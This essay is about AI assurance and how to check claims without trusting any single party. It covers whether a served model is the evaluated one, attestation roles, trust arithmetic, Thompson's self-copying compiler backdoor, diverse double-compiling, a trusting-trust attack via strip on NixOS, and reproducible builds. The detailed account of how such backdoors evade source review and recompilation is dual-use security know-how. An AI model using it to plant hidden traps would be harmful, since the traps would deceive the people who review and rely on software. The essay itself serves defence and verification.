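# Verifying the Verifier: AI Assurance That Does Not Depend on Trusting Any One Party

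## What it means to verify a verifier

AI assurance means giving people outside an AI company good grounds to believe what the company says about its systems. A developer usually publishes a system card, which describes a model and its safety test results. Customers, regulators and foreign governments act on it. Someone has to check the card, and whoever does becomes another party that everyone else has to trust. Verifying a verifier means checking that party too, or reducing how much depends on its honesty.

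The audited party is the company, state or operator making a claim. The verifier is the person, organisation, program or machine that checks the claim, and the relying party is whoever acts on the verdict. Technical papers often call the audited party the "prover"; *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes the terms "prover" and "verifier" from a 1985 computer security paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes this work from verification in the usual programming sense, in which programmers examine a system they control. An outside verifier has to rely on the signals that whoever controls the system chooses to send.

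### One claim, taken apart

One claim serves as the example from here on: "the model that was evaluated is the model now being served". A stranger who accepts it from a company's own report has to believe at least this much:

- The company ran the tests it describes and reported the results it got.
- The report identifies one fixed version of the model, rather than a product line.
- The servers that answer customers run that version.
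- Everything around the model is the same too: the company's standing instructions to it (the system prompt), the filters, the tools, the numerical precision.
- None of this has changed since the tests, and it holds for every customer.

*Beyond Training* (2026) looked at the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none of them cryptographically signs the test results. A customer who passes the results on therefore cannot prove that they are unaltered.

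The link between the safety report and the model on the company's servers is weaker still. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using only public documents and ordinary access. Seven published quantitative safety results. Only one, Anthropic, named a fixed version that customers could also call, and even then some of the dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores across several internal versions. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering them was the one in the safety report. Replies include a model name, but outsiders have only the company's word that it is accurate. The model behind a name can also change. DeepSeek kept the label "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The scores measure what companies disclose and do not show that any company secretly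 swapped a model.

According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a provider could swap in a smaller model from the same family, a version compressed to lower numerical precision, a fine-tuned variant, or a different model altogether. A mismatch can also arise in public. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked high on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, but the entry was a version that Meta had customised to please human voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, according to The Decoder (2025). The label did include the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, but Meta did not mention that the results were not those of the freely available model. The released version later ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick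 AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) divide any safety claim about a hosted model into two assertions: that some system passed the test, and that the system a customer reaches today is that system. The first can be true when the second is false. To see how well a provider's own labels support the second, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, with the same settings, from March to May 2026, and recorded the "system fingerprint" returned with each answer. OpenAI describes this field as identifying the configuration behind the reply. Across 69,600 replies, each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies under its name. Three of the four names with a date attached, which customers treat as frozen, returned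 more than 75 different fingerprints. Since the field also reflects hardware and serving software, these changes do not prove that the model itself changed, and an outsider cannot find out whether it did.

### Why the checking never finishes

If the company hires an auditor to confirm every item on the list, the stranger has to ask whether the auditor saw the real servers, whether the auditor's software worked, and who wrote that software. A second auditor can check the first, but the same questions then apply to the second. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated mathematical proof, finds this regress even in the strictest kind of checking. It draws on Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that inspecting a program's code proves little, because someone may have tampered with the tools that compile it.

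A more recent example is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. All its verdicts depend on a small core called the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. The proof had no visible gaps, but it was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as excerpted by skybrian, it exploited a bug in the kernel, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported a reduced version. The release note from Lean (2026) acknowledges that a malicious program could have used the bug to get any statement, true or false, past the kernel.

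The polemic's conclusion that the regress remains unbroken is strictly correct, but some stopping points are better than others. Outsiders could read the Lean kernel, attack it and publish what they found, and the repair took an hour. They can't examine a company's internal records in this way.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the regress a mathematical form. It argues that no procedure can decide in general whether a self-modifying AI will keep a given safety property. It also argues that the same difficulty applies to an AI that supervises another, so adding a supervisor moves the problem without solving it. This argument is about behaviour, and it doesn't apply to the core of the running claim, that the model is the same, because any computer can check in finite time whether two files are identical. The stranger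 still has to worry about who controls the computer that makes the comparison.

In practice, the regress ends with ordinary precautions. Secure chips sign messages with a secret key, which the factory has to protect while installing it. Encryption helps, but it requires another key, which someone must have installed safely beforehand. In *RFC 9334*, the internet engineers' reference document on how machines can prove their state to each other, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call these "recursive problems". They note that at some factories the last line of protection is locked doors and limited access.

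A trust root is whatever a check relies on without verifying it, such as a key in a chip, a locked factory, or one's own laptop. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) defines trust the same way, as an assumption that every verification must introduce somewhere, and adds that the verifier decides where. So every design has a trust root, and designs differ in who controls it.

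### The principle

Verifying the verifier can therefore only mean that a claim can be checked against trust roots the audited party does not control, and that no single party can make a false claim pass by being dishonest.

Each half can hold without the other. If a company gives one independent auditor sole access to its servers, the root lies outside the company, but the auditor alone could pass a false claim. If the relying party needs approval from both the company and an auditor, neither can pass a false claim alone. But if the auditor works entirely from files the company prepared, the company controls the roots. "Control" here covers more than ownership, since a party controls a root if it can alter the root, replace it or choose its output without anyone noticing.

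The relying party's own computer is a single root of trust, but its owner has no reason to deceive themselves, so a check that runs there comes as close as a check can to not depending on trust in any one party.

### The tools

A handful of terms from cryptography and computer security come up in almost every design.

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different files that share one. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, and Abraham and Bucknall regard this as proof that an evaluation can be tied to an exact version. But a remote customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies.

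A commitment is a published hash that binds its author to some data without revealing the data. A developer could publish the hash of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) on the day of the tests. If the developer later showed an inspector a different file, the hashes would not match. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) mentions that the data stays secret only if it is hard to guess. Nobody can guess billions of weights, but anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches the published hash, so commitments to short answers need random padding.

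A digital signature shows who approved a message. The signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature does not show whether the message is true. A signed evaluation report may contain invented results, although the signer can no longer deny having signed it.

A nonce is a random number used only once. The verifier sends a fresh one and the other side must include it in the signed reply, so an old reply cannot pass for a new one. This dates the facts in the reply only roughly, because a machine may have collected them long before it signed them, as Birkholz and colleagues warn.

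The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a check to be reliable. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) shows how hard it is to eliminate this base entirely. In the project it describes, AI agents wrote programs that check the answers of automated logic solvers, and the design did not depend on trusting either the agents or the solvers. This caution was justified, because the project found errors in five solvers and three existing proof checkers that could make a false result pass. Yet each program has a "trust manifest" listing what users must still trust, and the project still relies on a proof kernel, compilers, the code that reads input files and a human's review of the specifications. It does not address attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

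### Who does what in an attestation

Remote attestation combines several of these tools. Hardware signs a report of what software a distant machine is running. The report contains a measurement, the hash of the software that the machine loaded, and the verifier compares it with a reference value, the measurement that the right software would produce. Birkholz and colleagues define the roles in this process.

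| Role | Task | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The audited party's server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware produces sound evidence | Usually the chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurement to expect | Often the AI company, as author of the software |
| Verifier | Compares evidence with reference values and issues a verdict | An auditor, a regulator or a program |
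| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | A customer, regulator or treaty partner |

The standard lets one organisation hold any combination of roles. If the same company runs the server, supplies the reference values and operates the verifier, customers learn from a passing verdict only that the company's own claims are consistent with each other.

Splitting the roles helps but is not enough. If the software is secret, outsiders cannot work out the reference value for themselves. Imamura observes that they then learn from a match only that something with this hash is running, and must trust the supplier of the value for everything else. Because verifiers sign their verdicts, a relying party needs a trust relationship with just one entity. Birkholz and colleagues count this as a convenience, but by the principle above it is also a weakness, because that entity can pass a false claim. They describe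 a remedy in which the relying party first makes the verifier attest to its own software. This catches a verifier running tampered code, but it also requires an endorser and reference values.

### Removing trust, moving it and spreading it

Designers often advertise a system as "trustless". Usually it has done something more modest.

Removing trust means that the relying party no longer needs another party's word at all. For example, a user who recomputes the hash of a published program does not need the developer's statement about that hash. The user must still trust their own computer and tools, but managing that trust is up to them.

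Attestation moves trust from one party to another. A customer relies less on the company that operates a server and more on the manufacturer of its chips. This can be an improvement, because a chipmaker has less to gain from one AI company's false claim. But Ristea and Mavroudis note that attestation does not protect against a provider who controls the entire attestation infrastructure. Whether the change is an improvement also depends on who might attack. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks today's hardware protections are good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them against the United States or China.

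Spreading trust means requiring several parties to agree before a claim is accepted, so that a liar needs accomplices. Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design*, a note on decentralised systems, gives the example of assuming that at least seven of a committee's ten members are honest. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, that assumption has about a 1.3% chance of being false.

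### What the arithmetic shows

In this example, three parties are each corrupt with probability 0.1, and we assume for now that they are independent. A corrupt party may be dishonest, or it may have had a break-in it never noticed.

In a chain, each party does a different job, and any one of them can ruin the result. A chip manufacturer, a supplier of reference values and a verification service often form such a chain. If each is independently sound with probability 0.9, all three are sound with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chain fails with probability 0.271. A customer who trusted only one of these parties would face a risk of 0.1. Extra layers of checking can therefore leave people worse off if each layer adds a party that everyone must trust.

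If instead all three do the same job separately and a claim passes only when all three approve, a false claim can get through only if all three are corrupt, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But any one of them can now block a true claim, and the probability that at least one is corrupt is again 0.271.

The figure of 0.001 holds only if the three checkers fail independently. Suppose that with probability 0.02 one event corrupts all three, such as a flaw in a chip they all use, a stolen key or a government order. The risk is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, some twenty times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and hiring more checkers barely reduces the risk of it.

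| Design | Three parties | Four parties |
|---|---|---|
| Fails if any one is corrupt | 0.271 | 0.344 |
| Fails only if all are corrupt, independently | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| The same, with a common cause of probability 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But the pattern holds for any small numbers. Once the checkers are more likely to all fail from a common cause than to all fail separately, money is better spent on making them different from one another than on adding more.

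Using different checkers does help against accidental bugs. Programmers have written several independent kernels for Lean, and Lean (2026) reports in a talk that disagreements between them expose bugs that none would catch alone. This helps less against an attacker. Nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language, did not have the kernel bug of July 2026, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both. The two bugs arose independently, but an attacker can look for both and combine them, and multiplying the checkers' failure probabilities does not account for that.

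Checkers can also share a fault from the time they are written. Philipp had separate AI agents write two checkers for most kinds of answer, using different tools, so that a false answer would have to pass both. But the agents that wrote the second checker had read the theory behind the first, and both checkers follow the same specification. If that specification is wrong, both will give the same wrong result.

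## When the tool that does the checking is compromised

A customer who recomputes a model's hash on their own laptop still depends on the compilers used to build the hashing program. One compiler translated the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, into machine code, and an older compiler produced that compiler. If someone tampered with either compiler, the hashing program could report a match for the wrong file even if its source code is flawless.

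Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in 1974, in a study of the Multics operating system. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) quotes their warning that a trap door in a compiler can "maintain itself" when people recompile the compiler. Ken Thompson made the attack famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

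### Thompson's three stages

Thompson begins with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. His solution stores the text of the program's main part as a list of characters and prints that list twice, once as data and once as ordinary text. Together, the two printouts make up the whole source. Such a program is easy for another program to write, and it can carry any amount of extra text, which it copies along with the rest.

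The next stage shows that a compiler can contain information that no longer appears in its source. The C compiler was written in C. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and the compiler's source had a rule that amounts to "for `\n`, output `\n`". The rule doesn't give the numerical code for a new line, because the existing compiler binary supplies it. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v` for a vertical tab. The existing binary rejects the new symbol, so the programmer writes the tab's code, 11, into the source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace 11 with `\v` in the source, and every later compiler will still output 11.

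In the last stage, Thompson used the same method to plant a backdoor. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his choosing as well as the user's real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change. When the compiler compiled its own source, this change used the self-copying trick to insert both changes into the new compiler. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed binary produced a tampered compiler, which in turn produced a tampered login program.

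Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. He also altered the disassembler, the tool that displays machine code, to hide the trap. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* includes Thompson's later account of how the experiment ended. He had made a mistake that caused the compiler to grow by one byte with each recompilation. The group noticed and tinkered with it until the self-copying part broke, and Thompson was not sure they ever realised what had happened.

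Criminals have since attacked developers' tools too, though without self-copying code. In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's development software. The security company FireEye estimated that the doctored copy added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps.

### What reading and recompiling miss

Reading the source can't reveal Thompson's trap, because the trap exists only in the binary. Recompiling the compiler doesn't remove it either, because the tampered compiler puts it back. Reviewers could study the binary, but Wheeler considers this impractical for large industrial compilers, which change constantly.

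Developers often test a compiler by having it compile its own source, having the result compile the source again, and checking that the two outputs are identical. A tampered compiler passes this test too if it copies its trap exactly into each output.

Monperrus (2026), in *TinyMonOS*, relies on this test for a compiler, assembler and linker that Anthropic's Claude wrote from scratch. The compiler gcc built the first version of these tools, the first built a second, and the second built a third that was byte-for-byte identical to the second. Monperrus concludes that the second version no longer depends on gcc's code generator, which is correct if gcc was not compromised. If gcc had inserted a self-copying trap in the first version, the second and third would both contain it and still be identical. The risk here is tiny because nobody could easily have prepared gcc to recognise a compiler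 that did not exist yet, not because the two versions matched.

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody can follow this completely, because even someone who writes their own compiler needs a program to turn it into machine code and a processor to run it. AI agents can now write a whole set of tools quickly (Claude's took 6.2 hours of agent activity), but Monperrus wrote none of that code, so it doesn't meet Thompson's condition either.

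Wheeler objects that everyone has to trust others for most things. He thinks the attack was so serious because people had no practical way to verify independently that a compiler's binary matched its source. Thompson was right that no amount of source-level checking would protect them, but people can also compare what different compilers produce.

### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer suggested this remedy in a short post in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its conditions and tested it. The checker needs the suspect compiler's binary, its source code, and an unrelated compiler that can compile this source. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler's makers say that they built it by having it compile itself, the procedure is:

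1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output, bit for bit, with the suspect binary.

If the makers used a different compiler, such as an older version, step 1 starts from the source of that parent compiler instead.

The method works even though different compilers rarely produce the same file from the same source. Two C compilers will translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different machine code, but both translations print 4. Similarly, step 1 yields a program whose bytes differ from the suspect binary's but which should behave the same way, because both come from the same source. A compiler's behaviour consists of producing files, so the two should produce the same file in step 2.

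For example, suppose there are two compilers, Ash and Birch, and Ash is under suspicion. Ash compiles its own source into a 100-kilobyte file. Birch produces less compact code, so it compiles Ash's source into a 140-kilobyte file. A trap like Thompson's, aimed at Ash, adds 2 kilobytes.

| File (size in kilobytes) | No trap | Trap in Ash only | Trap in Birch only | Same trap in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
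| Ash as distributed | 100 | 102 | 100 | 102 |
| Ash recompiled with itself | 100 | 102 | 100 | 102 |
| Step 1: Ash's source compiled with Birch | 140 | 140 | 142 | 142 |
| Step 2: Ash's source compiled with the result of step 1 | 100 | 100 | 102 | 102 |
| Step 3: comparison with Ash as distributed | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |

The first two rows are always equal, so recompiling Ash with itself reveals nothing. When only Ash contains the trap, the procedure detects it because the suspect binary never runs and so cannot copy its trap into the output. If only Birch contains a trap aimed at Ash, the result is a false alarm. The method fails only in the last column.

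### What the proof requires

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that a match means the suspect binary corresponds to its source, and a separate program checked the proof. The result depends mainly on the unrelated compiler translating this particular source correctly, so that compiler must not contain a trap that affects this source. The computer that runs the procedure, the tool that compares the files and the way the files are obtained must also be free of tampering.

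Another of his proofs shows that, conversely, the files will match if nobody has tampered with anything. This requires the compiler's source to describe a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise an untampered compiler can fail the test, for instance because it writes the time of day into its output. The unrelated compiler need not be deterministic. Wheeler reports on his page about the dissertation that another program confirmed that the assumptions of each proof do not contradict one another. Whoever runs the check still has to establish that the assumptions hold in practice.

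A match does not show that the source is harmless. In 2016, developers found that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not normally catch this, because it only establishes that reviewers are reading the right source. Reviewers also have to read every version, because an attacker could put a self-copying trap into the source of version 2 and delete it from version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the trap would survive in version 3's binary.

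### The demonstrations

Wheeler first tested the Tiny C Compiler, tcc, with the much larger GCC as the unrelated compiler. The files did not match. After a long search he found two bugs, neither of them malicious: tcc mishandled a conversion between number formats, and it left two bytes unset when it stored certain constants, so the values of those bytes depended on the environment in which tcc ran. After he changed tcc's source to avoid both bugs, the files were identical.

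The Lisp test was the only one that included a malicious compiler, which the researcher Goerigk had written along with a correct one. Both compiled a simple arithmetic program correctly and reproduced themselves from the clean source. Diverse double-compiling gave a match for the correct binary and a mismatch for the malicious one. A listing of the differences immediately showed special treatment of a login program, which no legitimate compiler needs.

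Wheeler also tested the method on GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, to see whether it worked at scale. According to his dissertation, attempts to check the GCC binary shipped with the Fedora distribution failed because Fedora had not recorded enough detail about how it built the file. Wheeler therefore built GCC 3.0.4 himself and checked it with a compiler from Intel. The files again differed at first, because GCC's build process copied one library from an earlier stage when, according to its documentation, it should have recompiled it. After he corrected this, the two files matched bit for bit.

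The GCC test shows that the method works on a large compiler. Wheeler had built the copy he checked, so the result does not establish that the copies of GCC in use at the time were clean. He also left the assembler, the linker and the operating system out of the comparison.

### Why the unrelated compiler can be a bad one

Wheeler calls the unrelated compiler "trusted" only in the sense that there is good reason to think it contains nothing that would change this one result. Birch has to handle only a single program correctly, so it could be slow, lack most features and insert a back door into every banking program it compiles, and still expose a trap in Ash.

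Using Birch to check Ash is safer than replacing Ash with Birch. If people switched to Birch, an attacker would only have to tamper with that one compiler. When Birch serves as a check, the attacker has to tamper with both compilers in a way that has exactly the same effect when they compile Ash's source. The attacker must also guess which compiler the defender will use for the check, because the defender can choose one after the attack, repeat the test with several others, or write a new one and keep it secret.

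This is how diversity can replace trust in any one tool, provided the tools really differ. In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that different people wrote to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that diverse double-compiling uses only one input, the compiler's source, and that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same elaborate sabotage by accident. Against deliberate sabotage, he recommends several kinds of difference:

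- The two compilers share no code, and ideally nobody ever used the suspect compiler to build the other one.
- The unrelated compiler is older than the suspect, so its makers could hardly have prepared a trap for it.
- The check runs on a different type of processor and operating system.
- Someone rewrites the source without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, so that a trap no longer recognises it.

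As far as Wheeler knows, the first public use of the method outside his own work fell short of this ideal. Developers rebuilt GNU Mes, a small C compiler, on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes the result but points out that the three systems shared much of their software, including the GCC family. The developers later used tcc as well.

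AI is making unrelated compilers much cheaper to produce. Monperrus mentions an Anthropic project in which sixteen AI agents wrote a C compiler capable of building Linux for about $20,000, although it still needed GCC's assembler and linker. Claude's compiler in *TinyMonOS* supports only a small dialect of C, so it could not check GCC. The agent also found and fixed 57 defects in it. Many defects in the whole system produced no error message, but in a comparison of this kind even a silent defect is likely to show up as a mismatch. A greater danger is that defenders might all use compilers written by the same AI model. Anyone who had corrupted that model could then place matching traps in all of them, which would be a common-cause failure.

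### Traps outside the compiler

Thompson said that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with strip, a small tool that removes unneeded information from compiled programs. The researchers tampered with one copy of strip, which is among the roughly twenty ready-made programs from which the NixOS distribution builds everything else. That copy altered each later copy of strip, even though the source code was clean, and the later copies altered other programs.

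The researchers then built a complete graphical installer. Of the 3,791 installer programs they could start from the command line, 3,790 displayed the harmless message they had planted. The exception was Firefox, whose build does not run `strip`. Everything built successfully, and the distribution's tests for the installer found nothing wrong.

Diverse double-compiling misses this attack if the same tampered strip processes the files on both sides of the comparison, because both then contain the trap and match. Independent rebuilding of ordinary software fails for the same reason when everyone starts from the same ready-made programs. Wheeler had foreseen the problem and proposed counting every suspect component as part of "the compiler", up to all the software on the machine, and running the check on a separate system. The attack therefore defeats a narrow use of the method. A wider use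 takes more work, because the checker needs the source of every component and independent tools to process it.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Another defence is to stop inheriting old binaries. A Linux distribution has to start from some ready-made programs, called its seed, because it takes a compiler to build a compiler. The seed for the Guix distribution was once about 250 megabytes of binaries that nobody could realistically inspect, according to *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022). Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that more than 22,000 packages could be traced back to a 357-byte program.

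This program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips any comments and writes each pair as one byte. The digits 58, for example, become a byte that an x86 processor treats as an instruction to fetch a value from memory. A patient person with the processor's manual can check all 357 bytes by hand. hex0 then builds a slightly more capable program, which builds the next, and so on through simple assemblers to a basic C compiler. That compiler builds GNU Mes, which builds a version of tcc, which leads to old versions of GCC and finally to modern ones. If all the tools come from this chain, an old tampered compiler cannot pass on its trap.

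Verifying the build involves more than checking the 357-byte seed. In 2023 Guix still needed a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes to direct the first steps of the build. People also have to review the source code of every step, and the C part of Mes alone runs to about 5,000 lines.

Other projects have taken up the approach:

- *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) presented a similar route for the programming language OCaml, and reported that C, Java and Rust already had routes to what were then recent compilers.
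- Nieuwenhuizen (2026), in *Please review the draft for January's report*, noted that a student had brought Guix's chain to NixOS as a bachelor's thesis, and that the work had been merged on 28 January 2026.
- Guix 1.5 added complete chains for the Zig and Mono compilers, according to Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More*.
- Huberdeau (2026), in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, presented a C compiler that can build itself and tcc from readable source using only a shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

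A shell is far larger than 357 bytes, so nobody will check one by hand. But a checker can run the same build in several shells, such as bash, dash, ksh and zsh, and compare the results. Huberdeau proposes using the compiler for diverse double-compiling in this way. The check on GNU Mes, which is itself a link in Guix's chain, showed that small seeds and diverse tools work well together.

Maintainers of major software can also make these chains harder to build by adding dependencies. GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and the standard C library on Linux has required Python since 2018, so volunteers have to work out how to build them using older versions.

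### Hardware and microcode

The processor could contain the trap instead. Thompson warned that a well-hidden flaw in microcode, the built-in software that controls how a processor carries out its instructions, would be "almost impossible to detect". Wheeler answers that microcode is software, so diverse double-compiling also applies to it. But applying it requires access to the microcode's source code and the exact bytes in the processor.

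Physical circuits are harder to check. Wheeler thinks the method could work in principle, with independent design tools in place of the unrelated compiler and powerful microscopes in place of the file comparison. But real chips have small random defects, so even untampered chips would often differ. Even chip designers often have no legal right to see everything a factory puts on their chips. And a result for one chip doesn't apply to the next one off the production line.

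Wheeler also considers a self-copying hardware trap much less likely than a software one, because chip-making tools work at too low a level to identify what to sabotage. This argument applies only to traps that copy themselves. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor that a single employee at a chip factory could have produced.

Running the procedure on different kinds of processor helps if a faulty chip corrupts the compilation, since the attacker would then need matching traps in both kinds. But it can't detect a chip that alters the finished program's behavior only as it runs, because the file on the disk still matches its source. To guard against this, a customer can compute the model's hash on machines with processors from different manufacturers, so that a false match would require a trap in each of them.

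## Rebuilding software to check that it matches its source

Most people run programs that someone else compiled. Even if the compiler is clean, an intruder on the build machine can change the local copy of the source just before the build, add code during it or replace the finished file afterwards, all without altering the published source. A customer who hashes the download can confirm that it is the file the supplier released, but not that it was built from the source that reviewers read.

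An attack of this kind on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, came to light in 2020. Intruders on the company's build system swapped one source file during a build and then restored the original, so SolarWinds itself signed and shipped a backdoored update. Cannon (2026) cites the case in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* to show that tampering during a build is a real danger.

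### How a rebuild closes the gap

A build is reproducible if any party can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the program from the same source code, build environment and instructions. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, gives this as the definition of the Reproducible Builds project, which promotes the practice across free software. The check has four steps:

1. The developer publishes the source with a record of the exact compiler, libraries and settings. Debian, a large Linux distribution, keeps this record in a "buildinfo" file.
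2. The developer builds the program and releases it.
3. A stranger recreates the recorded environment on another machine and builds the same source.
4. The stranger compares the hash of the result with the hash of the released file, and publishes the outcome.

If an intruder added code on the developer's build machine, the released file contains that code, but a file that a stranger builds from the source does not, so the two files' hashes differ.

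One honest rebuilder is enough to expose the substitution, because anyone who doubts the reported mismatch can repeat the build. This is true even if nine other rebuilders falsely report a match. If five independent rebuilders each have only a 50% chance of honestly checking a given release, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

A match reported by someone else is weaker evidence than one users find by rebuilding the program themselves. Users who rely on one rebuilder's report are trusting that rebuilder, so cautious users can require several rebuilders to agree. They also need to check that their own copy is identical to the one the rebuilders examined, because an attacker could send a doctored file to one victim and leave the public download unchanged.

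Rebuilding also shows which source code an attestation measurement corresponds to. If the software is public and its build is reproducible, a verifier can compute the reference value from the source instead of accepting it from the company under audit.

Arko and Asad (2026) describe Kettle, a system their company, Confidential.ai, developed to run software builds inside enclaves, which are parts of a machine that hardware isolates from its owner. A verifier rebuilds Kettle's whole machine image from public source, checks that its measurement matches the published one, and from then on accepts only machines that report that measurement. The verifier still has to inspect the source and trust their own tools, but does not have to trust whoever distributes the image. According to Arko and Asad, an earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues recommended the same kind of rebuild but left it to future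 work.

### Why the same source gives different files

This check works only if the build gives the same result every time, and many builds don't. A program that displays its own build date will differ by a character or two between Monday and Tuesday, and its hash will be completely different. In *Nix*, Zwinger (2026) separates causes of these differences in the build environment, such as dates and folder names, from causes in the programming language.

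| Cause | How it changes the file | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | A tool writes the time of the build into the program | Give every tool the same fixed date, through a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| Paths | The program records the folder that held its source | Always use the same folder, or have the compiler leave the path out |
| File order | The system lists files in no guaranteed order, and the tool processes them as they come | Sort the list first |
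| Archive details | ZIP and TAR files store times and file owners | Overwrite these with fixed values |
| Environment variables | The build copies in local settings, such as the number of processor cores | Clear the settings or fix their values |
| Parallelism | Tasks finish in a different order on a faster machine | Collect all the results, then write them in a fixed order |
| Data structures | Some languages go through their internal tables in random order | Sort the entries before writing them |

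Developers have tools for finding these problems. Diffoscope unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ. Disorderfs is a file system that deliberately behaves unpredictably, for instance by listing files in random order, so that a build that depends on their order fails during testing.

### The Nix study

Experts long doubted that reproducible builds could work beyond small or strictly curated collections. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) tested this on nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS and the largest that spans many programming languages. Its package manager, Nix, records everything that goes into each package and builds it in a sandbox that blocks access to anything else.

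The researchers took 17 snapshots of the collection, about four months apart, from July 2017 to April 2023. Between June and October 2024 they rebuilt the packages in each snapshot, for a total of 709,816 builds, and compared the results with the files the project had originally distributed. More than 99% of the builds succeeded in every snapshot. Apart from a dip in 2020, between 69% and 91% of packages were bit-for-bit identical to the originals, and the rate rose over time.

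The dip shows how much a single tool can affect reproducibility. An update to pip, the standard installer for Python packages, changed how it compiled files, and the share of reproducible Python packages fell to 6%. By April 2023 it had reached 98%. Perl packages stayed above 98% throughout, and Haskell packages stayed around 60%.

To find out why builds failed to match, the researchers automatically searched the differences for four known causes. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of the packages they analysed, environment variables and random build identifiers in 2.2% each, and details of the build machine's system in 1.3%. Together these explained only about a fifth of the failures. Most repairs seem to have been accidental. In a sample of 100 packages that became reproducible, 93 of the fixes did not mention reproducibility, and 76 were routine updates.

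Malka and colleagues conclude that reproducible builds work at scale, and for single packages the evidence is strong. But they always downloaded a package's compilers and libraries prebuilt from the project's own store, which let them test packages in parallel. A match therefore verifies only the last step of the build. If a tool in the store had contained malicious code, like the doctored copy of strip in the NixOS attack, it would have affected both builds being compared.

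*A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026), a larger successor study, covers 1,321,000 builds from 2015 to 2024. The reproducibility rate reached 93% in 2024, according to the June report of Reproducible Builds (2026).

### Debian, and why the last few percent matter

Debian runs two tests. One is a stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions, and an undated results page from Reproducible Builds gives a pass rate of 95.4% for the next release on ordinary PC processors. The other recreates the recorded build conditions and tries to match the files Debian distributes. In May 2026, Levsen reported pass rates on this test of 97.2% for the next release and 95.6% for the current one. The rate was 82.7% for the current release's security updates, which people tend to install quickly, although the failures came from only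 15 source packages.

Innocent failures can hide an attack. In May, 512 source packages in the next release failed the second test. Tampering with the build of one of them would not have raised a new alarm, because people already expected a mismatch. A package that used to match and suddenly stops matching is much more suspicious.

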